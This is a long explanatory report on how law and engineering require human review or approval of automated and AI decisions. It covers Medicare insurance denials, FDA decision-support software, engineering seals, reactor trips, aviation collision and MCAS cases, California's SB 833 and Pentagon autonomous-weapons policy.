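Before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage based on the prediction without also looking at the patient's actual condition.

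### nH Predict: who decides when to ask the doctor

The best-known lawsuit about such predictions concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020. After a hospital stay, some patients move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. nH Predict uses data on similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay there, how much therapy they will need and where they will go next.

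Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors to cut off coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

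According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

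However, the company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator collects the records and either authorises more time or refers the case to a physician. The coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule, but if the tool predicts a 17-day stay, someone may start asking on day 17 whether the patient should leave. As with EviCore's threshold, a physician can sign every refusal while the tool influences which patients are refused and when.

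Pressure on staff would strengthen this influence. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites reporting on internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, a coordinator had a personal reason to send a patient's case to the physician on time, whatever the patient's own doctor thought.

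Many reports also repeat that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As with Medicare Advantage appeals in general, the reversals don't show how many unchallenged denials were wrong.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients can therefore sue over that promise, but not directly over the federal rule that requires a clinician's review, so an insurer that promised less might be harder to sue.

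In March 2026 the patients won access to much of the evidence they would need to tell whether human review was real or a formality. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians, what savings it expected, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI review board's documents on the tool, but not the source code or underlying data. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures.

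No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The patients also say they overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to reply that a court may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, but *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that the company raised this defence too late.

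Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool. Plaintiffs in a separate case against Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, the doctors could not have read the files before signing the denials.

### WISeR: review by companies that gain from refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required approval in advance. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including certain skin substitutes and an operation to treat a narrowed spinal canal. Private companies review requests for these procedures and may use AI.

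CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lets doctors either ask for permission before treating a patient or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays. Asking first is therefore voluntary, but a doctor who does not ask risks not being paid for the treatment.

WISeR's sign-off rule resembles California's. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, but "this requirement does not apply to affirmations", according to the CMS document quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *CMMI ushers in new era with WISeR model*. A doctor can resubmit a refused request or ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

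The way the companies are paid could encourage refusals. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that government auditors found CMS calculates the companies' pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". To counter this, CMS adjusts the payment for quality, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* also lets the agency withhold payment or expel a company for inaccurate decisions.

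But an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and billed for it, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. If the company refuses an operation and the patient decides against it for fear of the bill, there is no claim to appeal. The safeguard that takes away the company's payment therefore does not apply when a wrong refusal deters a patient from having treatment.

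DLA Piper also notes that when Medicare paid earlier auditors a share of what they recovered, the resulting denials created a large backlog of appeals. A bill introduced in Congress in December 2025 would ban the pilot and similar programs.

Early reports on the pilot are mostly negative. Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned, according to Hanson. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) found widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients, in an earlier release of about 1,000 pages. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026)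 called the pilot "horrendous", while federal officials defended it as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

These sources were looking for problems, and a new programme would probably have backlogs with or without AI. But the letters are harder to dismiss because they come from CMS, which designed WISeR. They also suggest that a clinician's signature was not enough, since CMS was questioning denials that its rules required a clinician to review.

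### Diagnosis: when a doctor's review keeps software unregulated

In diagnosis, American law uses the clinician's judgement for another purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Since 2016 a federal statute has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software must all meet:

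1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

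The FDA regulates software that looks for tumours on a scan as a medical device because it analyses images, however carefully a radiologist checks the results. Its maker must follow the device rules, which may include review before sale. Software that matches a patient's records to a published guideline can be exempt from those rules if the doctor can see how it made the match.

This is nearly the opposite of the EU's approach, in which adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification. The American condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so the software doesn't become a device just because busy doctors never open the explanation.

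The FDA revised its approach twice in January 2026. It published the 6 January version without public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still regards such software as outside the exclusion, but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

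In one of its examples, the FDA would not enforce the rules for software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as exercise or referral to a surgeon, because a doctor reviews the recommendation. Similar software for acute pain after an accident remains under full oversight. The FDA makes the same distinction between software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble and software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

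The FDA considers automation bias worse when someone must act urgently, so it does not accept that a doctor can independently review software meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this point from the condition on recommendations to the one on independent review, without changing its overall approach. The FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The same reasoning would also apply to a doctor who has four minutes to finish a non-urgent case, but the guidance is based on the intended task and does not set a minimum time for each patient.

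### Can a model that nobody can inspect pass the test?

A large neural network may reach a recommendation through billions of calculations that even its developers can't translate into medical reasons. Whether a doctor can "independently review the basis" of the recommendation depends on what counts as the basis.

Much of the FDA's guidance supports a lenient answer, because a developer could follow those parts with a model that nobody can inspect. The guidance recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the software, what data it used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. It lists "AI/ML techniques" among the possible methods and does not recommend disclosing the code or the model's internal values. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing.

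The guidance also recommends that the doctor be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. This is harder to satisfy, because test results can show that a model is usually right but don't explain why it recommends a drug for this patient.

Two programs might recommend a blood thinner in different ways. A guideline checker lists the five criteria in a published guideline and marks four as met. The doctor can open the record, find that the patient's supposed stroke came from a misread note about the patient's father, and reject the recommendation. A risk model trained on two million records displays only "87% likely to benefit", with a leaflet on its accuracy. The doctor can assess the patient independently, but can't find an error in how the model reached its prediction. If the doctor's assessment differs from the prediction, the doctor must choose between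 them largely on the model's reputation.

Even a model whose workings can't be inspected could cite the guideline and point to the relevant lines in the record, so that the doctor could check its recommendation. This seems a fair way to meet the condition, provided the cited evidence is enough to support the recommendation. A language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer, so the doctor has to check the evidence as well as the explanation.

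The condition is much harder to meet when the model is valuable because it detects something doctors can't. If it finds a risk in a combination of 200 ordinary test results, no doctor can work through the same combination. Following the model's advice may still be good for the patient, but the doctor would be relying primarily on the software. Device regulation suits this case better, because the FDA can examine evidence of the model's accuracy, which an individual doctor has no way to test.

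Under the guidance, developers may use other methods to enable independent review, and the FDA says only that they "may need" to test with users "in some cases". In a simple test, the developer could insert errors into the recommendations and see whether doctors who have the explanation reject more of the errors than doctors who don't.

### Treatment: what a clinician may approve, and what AI may not do

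Software usually drafts a treatment recommendation and a licensed clinician decides, with a few exceptions such as Utah's prescribing pilot. Texas wrote part of this into law in 2025. Under SB 1188, a practitioner may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment, but must review the records the AI creates to the state medical board's standards and tell patients about the use of AI.

Illinois went further for psychotherapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for support such as preparing notes. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must consent in writing. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the professional must review and approve it. AI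 may not make independent therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or mental state, or communicate therapeutically with the client. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

The law thus combines an approval requirement with a ban, and the different speeds of the work may explain why. A therapist can read and change a draft plan before the patient arrives, but in a live conversation the patient reads the chatbot's answer before a therapist could approve it.

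The ban also means that some people who can't get an appointment will have no therapist instead of an automated one, whether or not a particular system would help them. It may also miss much of what people use. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a general chatbot that never advertises therapy may fall outside it even if a user confides in it every night. Nevada passed a narrower law in 2025, which among other things forbids AI providers to claim that their systems can provide mental health care.

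California's AB 3030, in force since 2025, requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first. It can therefore send a message about a biopsy without the notice whether the doctor checked it against the pathology report or only skimmed it.

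State medical boards license and discipline doctors. In 2024 their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, issued guidance that makes doctors responsible for decisions they take with AI. Under the guidance, failing to apply human judgement to the AI's output is a breach of professional duty. A doctor who follows the AI should be able to give a medical rationale, and one who chooses a different treatment should document why. Malpractice law determines whether the doctor must also compensate an injured patient.

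Each of these duties is reasonable on its own, but together they make it slightly easier to agree with the AI than to overrule it. A doctor who rejects the AI's suggestion has to write a note that day, while one who accepts it may never have to explain the choice unless something goes wrong.

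## Engineering: the engineer's seal, the operator's override and systems that overrule people

An engineer who signs off a design is supposed to have been involved while it was taking shape, whereas a doctor reviewing an insurance refusal usually sees the case only after the software has assessed it. Licensed engineers in the United States each have a personal seal, now often a digital image. Building authorities generally won't permit a large building unless an engineer has sealed the structural drawings. This makes the seal an approval requirement, and the project can't go ahead if the engineer withholds it or doesn't respond.

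### What the engineer must do before sealing

States write their own engineering laws, but many borrow from templates by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state and territorial licensing boards. Under NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), being in "responsible charge" of work means having "direct control and personal supervision" of it. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) allow engineers to seal only work that is within their competence and under their responsible charge. They must meet four conditions and document that they did so:

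1. The client asked the engineer, or someone at the engineer's firm, for the work directly.
2. The engineer supervised the preparation of the documents and contributed to them before they were complete.
3. The engineer reviewed the final documents.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

The first condition is hard to meet for businesses that produce drawings and then look for someone willing to seal them. The second rules out checking the work only at the end. The fourth bars engineers from sealing a drawing if they need a manager's consent to change it.

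The engineer must also be able to prove all this. NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), training material from North Carolina's transport department, tells engineers that "the burden for demonstrating responsible charge lies with you". By contrast, a refused loan applicant who suspects that someone approved the decision without properly reviewing it has to find the evidence.

In a 1986 case, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) found that a chief engineer acted unethically by sealing his firm's plans without reviewing each in detail, even though there were too many for him to do so.

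The *Model Rules* let an engineer take over a design that someone else has finished, for example because the original engineer is unavailable. The successor must perform all the professional work, including the calculations and the research into building codes, but need not redo other work such as drafting. NCEES wrote this rule with human predecessors in mind. If a board applied it to a finished design from an AI system, the engineer would save little more than the drafting time.

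### Sealing a design that AI produced

Engineering bodies accept that engineers will use AI, and have mostly applied the existing rule to it. In August 2025, NCEES adopted a position statement, printed in its *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025), that leaves the licensed engineer ultimately responsible. Under the statement, engineers must check AI outputs independently before using them, and may not use AI to work outside their own competence. The methods, data and assumptions behind a result should be documented clearly enough for someone to verify it. The statement isn't binding by itself, and NCEES asks the state boards to write their own rules.

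The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors had already done so in July 2025, when it approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. These require an engineer to oversee all the data that goes into the AI system and to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

For a simple design this is a sensible test. Suppose an AI tool selects a steel beam to span 8 metres under a load of 20 kilonewtons per metre, safety factors included. The engineer can work out the greatest bending moment by hand:

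20 × 8² ÷ 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres.

With ordinary steel that yields at 275 newtons per square millimetre, the beam needs a section modulus (a measure of its resistance to bending) of at least 582 cubic centimetres. If the tool has chosen a beam with a modulus of 450 cubic centimetres, the engineer will know within minutes that it is too weak.

The test is harder to apply if the tool has searched 50,000 possible roof trusses for the lightest. An engineer with conventional software can confirm that the chosen truss carries the load, but can't repeat the search. A literal reading of the guidelines might forbid such a tool. It would be more reasonable to ask the engineer to reproduce the proof that the truss is safe, since the public is not in danger if a slightly lighter one exists.

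NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies responsible charge to a hypothetical environmental engineer whose mentor used to check the engineer's drafts but has retired. The engineer uses unfamiliar AI tools to draft a report on groundwater pollution and to design changes to the site's infrastructure. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that some dimensions don't line up and that the plans lack safety features required by local regulations.

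The ethics board found that the engineer acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge. It did not object to the drafting tool itself. It found the report acceptable in part, but the engineer had uploaded the client's confidential data without permission and left out technical citations.

The board thinks an engineer should treat AI somewhat like an intern, setting the constraints, challenging the recommendations and accepting a result only after understanding it. The comparison is limited because a supervisor learns over time which mistakes a particular intern makes, and an intern who doesn't understand a regulation may ask about it. The tool in this case produced plans that looked complete but lacked the safety features. The board does ask for "at least" as much scrutiny as human work receives, which allows for more.

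The ruling is also in some tension with the NSPE definition of responsible charge it relies on. Under that definition, reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough, yet the board was satisfied with the engineer's control over a report that software drafted and the engineer then checked. Perhaps the difference is that the engineer had observed the site for over a year and already knew what the report should contain.

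Sealing fraud adds to the problem of engineers who check too little. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) describe a rise in alleged cases, in which people copy real engineers' seals or invent new ones, sometimes through online brokers. A committee proposed defining the seal as a sign that the professional is in "responsible control" of the document. The current *Model Law* defines it only as "a symbol, image, or list of information". The council was due to vote in August 2026 on sending the proposed wording to its drafting committee.

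The committee conceded that new definitions would not stop the fraud. It also heard a proposal to replace seals with bank-style authentication, which would help to establish who sealed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the engineer had read the drawings.

### Machines that don't wait for permission

Unlike a design, an overheating nuclear reactor cannot wait for an engineer to finish checking, so reactors have protection systems that shut them down, or "trip" them, without human approval. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, four separate channels measure quantities such as pressure and temperature. If readings from two of the four pass a limit, the system cuts the power to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. Because a trip requires any two of the four channels, one faulty sensor can neither trip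 the reactor nor prevent a trip.

Operators can trip the reactor at any time, but they have no power to refuse a trip. American rules incorporate a technical standard under which a protective action, once begun, must run to completion. This asymmetry makes sense because a needless trip costs the owner some electricity sales, whereas a missed one could damage the core.

People can still interfere with other safety systems, as the operators did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because they inferred from their instruments that the reactor had too much water. Water was actually escaping through a valve that had stuck open, and about half the core melted.

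Safety analysts in Germany and some other countries assume that operators contribute nothing in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, partly to avoid relying on hurried diagnoses. Operators may still act in that time, but the plant has to be safe even if they don't.

### Time available and time needed

Engineers determine whether a person can realistically intervene by comparing the time available with the time needed. The time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment when action would still prevent the harm. The time needed is how long a person takes to notice the sign, diagnose the problem and act, plus how long the equipment takes to respond.

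Suppose a storage tank is filling with solvent and its level rises by 1% a minute. An alarm sounds at 85%, so the operator has 15 minutes before the tank overflows. The times below are invented.

| Step | Remote valve works | Someone must walk to a hand valve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Diagnose the problem | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Act | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
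| Valve closes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| **Time needed** | **7 minutes** | **16 minutes** |

In the first case, the operator has eight minutes to spare. In the second, the tank overflows a minute before the valve closes even though the operator has made no mistake, so the operator does not have a veto over the spill.

A realistic analysis uses times measured in drills or simulators, includes slow crews as well as average ones, and leaves a margin. A small margin also makes mistakes more likely. In SPAR-H, a method published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005, an operator with a normal amount of time fails to carry out an action about once in 1,000 attempts. If the operator has only just enough time, the rate rises to once in 100. If there is too little time, the method treats failure as certain.

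### What an operator's response to an alarm is worth

Chemical companies use layer-of-protection analysis to quantify how much an operator contributes to safety. They estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failing when needed. By convention, they assign a failure probability of 0.1 to a suitable operator response to an alarm, which is equivalent to assuming a 90% catch rate in human review.

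Suppose that the controls which normally stop the tank from overfilling fail once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The company tolerates a major spill no more than once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year. It has an alarm with an operator, and an automatic shut-off that fails once in 100 demands. The expected frequency of spills is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

so the tank just meets the target. Without the credit for the operator, the company would need a shut-off that failed only once in 1,000 demands, which would cost more to build and test. Companies therefore have a reason to claim the credit whether or not the operator deserves it.

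The figure of 0.1 is a rule of thumb. A 2001 handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, allows it only for a simple, well-documented action with clear indications and at least ten minutes to respond. The operator who has to walk to the hand valve has more than ten minutes but still can't act in time, so should receive no credit.

The alarm must also be independent of whatever went wrong. If the tank overfills because its level gauge has stuck, and the alarm relies on the same gauge, the alarm won't sound. The expected frequency of spills from stuck gauges is then ten times what the calculation suggests. A similar failure happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol, so the alarms that depended on it never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it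 wasn't working either, and the escaping fuel exploded.

A second alarm doesn't justify a second factor of 0.1 if the same operator has to answer it, because an operator who misunderstood the first will probably misunderstand the second. Too many alarms can make matters worse, even though each one nominally gives the operator a chance to intervene. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

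### Überlingen: a crew that followed the controller

Aviation regulators have had to decide what a crew should do when a person and a machine give opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues a spoken command to climb or descend. The two units coordinate by radio so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

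A Swiss air traffic controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning. The controller noticed the conflict late and instructed the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated the instruction and the crew kept descending. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

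The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different plan. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If both had ignored it, the Russian jet would have descended while the cargo aircraft stayed level, which would probably have prevented the collision too. The controller couldn't see the TCAS commands and didn't know there was a second plan.

German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Russian crew's manual gave priority to the controller, so it would be unfair to put what happened down to the crew's distrust of machines. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller against TCAS and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets. The evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

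In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. Once a crew reports a TCAS command, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. Pilots may still refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft, which gives them a narrow veto that controllers don't have.

### The 737 MAX: an override that crews couldn't use in time

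The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because the pilots were right to resist its software. In certain conditions, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

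Pilots could override MCAS by countering it with switches on the control column, then cutting electric power to the stabiliser with two more switches. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that they would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. Congressional investigators later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

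The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but never cut power to the stabiliser trim motor. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew had to diagnose a fault in a system they didn't know existed. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them deal with it.

The Ethiopian crew had received instructions issued after the first crash, and they cut the electric power. By then the stabiliser was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the force of the air on the tail prevented them from turning the backup wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power to try to raise the nose, but MCAS pushed it down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

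The crews' actions also mattered. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover them, including the crew's failure to reduce thrust, which made the wheel harder to turn. But in 2019 the NTSB had also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing's tests had not reproduced the other warnings that a faulty sensor would trigger, such as a violently shaking control column. Safety assessments have to be based on ordinary crews, even if an exceptional crew might have saved either aircraft.

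Before the 737 MAX returned to service, US regulators required new pilot training and limits on the MCAS software. MCAS now compares two sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It can activate only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column, so they no longer have to diagnose the problem within seconds to override it.

Which of them has the relevant information is a better guide to whether people should obey a machine or be able to refuse it than any single accident. Überlingen may seem to favour obedience because TCAS had data on what the other aircraft had been told to do, and the controller didn't. The 737 MAX may seem to favour refusal because MCAS had one false reading, while the pilots had other instruments and could feel the aircraft diving. Neither crew had time to work out which source to trust, so regulators and manufacturers have to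 settle the order of priority before the flight.

### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to do this for systems based on machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper divides them into three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives |
| 1B | Helps a person to choose a decision or action |
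| 2A | Cooperates with a person by carrying out assigned tasks |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person towards a shared goal, and can propose changes to the plan |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it |

The scale is useful because it separates 3A from 3B. EASA's example of a reason for 3B is to keep an aircraft safe when human oversight has been lost, for instance if the pilot collapsed. But a system can leave the pilot a veto and still step in when the pilot is unconscious. American F-16 fighters have a conventional program that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. The program waits until almost the last moment, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and the pilot can override it.

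TCAS and MCAS are also conventional software, so the levels don't apply to them. But a machine-learning system with the powers of the original MCAS might qualify as 3A, since the pilots could override it. They had to do so within seconds, which the level wouldn't reflect, so a time analysis would still be needed. EASA's first detailed regulatory proposal on AI, published in November 2025, covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves level 3 for later.

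### California's SB 833: approval before every action

In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney tried to establish a general approval requirement for AI in critical infrastructure, such as dams, energy and transport, with his bill SB 833. His office's *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI* calls the bill a set of "commonsense safeguards". It did not become law. The Senate passed it 37–0 in June 2025, and an Assembly committee approved it 15–0 the next month, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The Assembly's appropriations committee then held it back on 13 August 2026, shortly before the end of the session, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

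The bill would have required a person to monitor the AI system in real time and to approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. It would have applied only to state agencies, not to private electricity companies. Each agency would have had to train at least one employee for the task and assess its systems every year.

An approval requirement suits some of this work. If an AI system proposes tomorrow's pumping schedule for a state canal, an engineer has all afternoon to review it. But a system that adjusts the pumps every two seconds makes 43,200 adjustments a day, too many for anyone to approve one by one.

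Successive drafts of the bill handled this problem differently. An early version exempted only existing systems, and only if waiting for a person would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. The July 2025 version let the agency's own oversight staff replace prior approval with periodic review whenever they found approval "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. Nearly any approval step disrupts a system designed to run without one, so an agency could have used this exception for most of what it did. The amended bill also dropped a duty to report serious AI failures, which had set a four-hour deadline for the most urgent cases.

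A better exception would have required the agency to show, for each type of action, that a person needed more time than was available. The agency could then have used automatic limits for those actions, such as a maximum water level that the AI system could not change, and kept prior approval for the rest. McNerney had more success with SB 813, which sets up independent assessments of AI safety risks. The governor signed it, according to McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

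### Who approves code that AI has written?

Some of the fastest automatic systems are software, which AI now writes too. Reviewers have time to check that code at the design stage. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and subjects it to the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must record which models they used.

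This rule is weaker than responsible charge, at least as Harper describes it. The reviewer must check the code for errors, security flaws and safety problems before it is added to the program, but does not need to have helped design it. Under this rule, a programmer could ask an AI system for a change and send the result for review to a colleague who had never seen the project.

Civil aviation relies less on anyone's reading of the code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them. For the most critical functions, someone other than the author must do much of the checking, and the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The same rules apply whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

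Independence matters for the same reason as with the alarm and the stuck gauge. Suppose an AI system writes a program that keeps a drone at least 100 metres above the ground, but mistakes the altimeter's readings in feet for metres. If the same system also writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake in them, and every test will pass. A reviewer who sees clean code and passing tests will probably approve the program, and the drone will be able to descend to about 30 metres. A colleague who wrote even one test from the altimeter's manual would probably catch the error.

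## Defence: human approval of targets, autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

American policy sets different requirements for human approval for three kinds of decision. A weapon may select its own targets if senior officials have approved the weapon beforehand. A nuclear launch requires human action. When software only recommends a target, the armed forces follow their ordinary procedures for approving a strike.

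### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the pilot is only semi-autonomous, although nobody steers it after launch. The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, a 2026 bill, defines autonomous weapon systems in much the same way.

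The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that the phrase refers to broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

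Suppose a commander releases a drone to attack enemy air-defence radars in a 20-kilometre square over the next two hours, after checking that no allied radar is there. After 70 minutes the drone detects a radar signal and dives at the source. The commander has exercised judgement over the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody has approved this particular attack. If an allied radar unit drove into the square after the commander's check, the drone may hit it.

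An approval requirement would give an operator a chance to notice the allied unit. It would also need a radio link, which the enemy would probably try to jam. If the drone has to wait for an answer, it will not attack when none arrives. This protects the allied unit, but it also lets the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link. That vulnerability is one of the main military arguments for autonomy.

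The directive limits what the drone may do alone. A weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it should stop or get further input from the operator. Trained operators also need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

### Senior review and its exemptions

The under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Before troops receive it, the same group must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They consider the weapon's design, its test results and a legal review. Any one of these officials can therefore veto the weapon, but they do not review individual attacks.

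The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle from sudden or massed attacks by hitting incoming missiles and other equipment;
- supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, again by hitting equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

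The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress addressed these waivers in its defence act for fiscal year 2026, and the Institute for Law & AI considers that provision particularly important for oversight.

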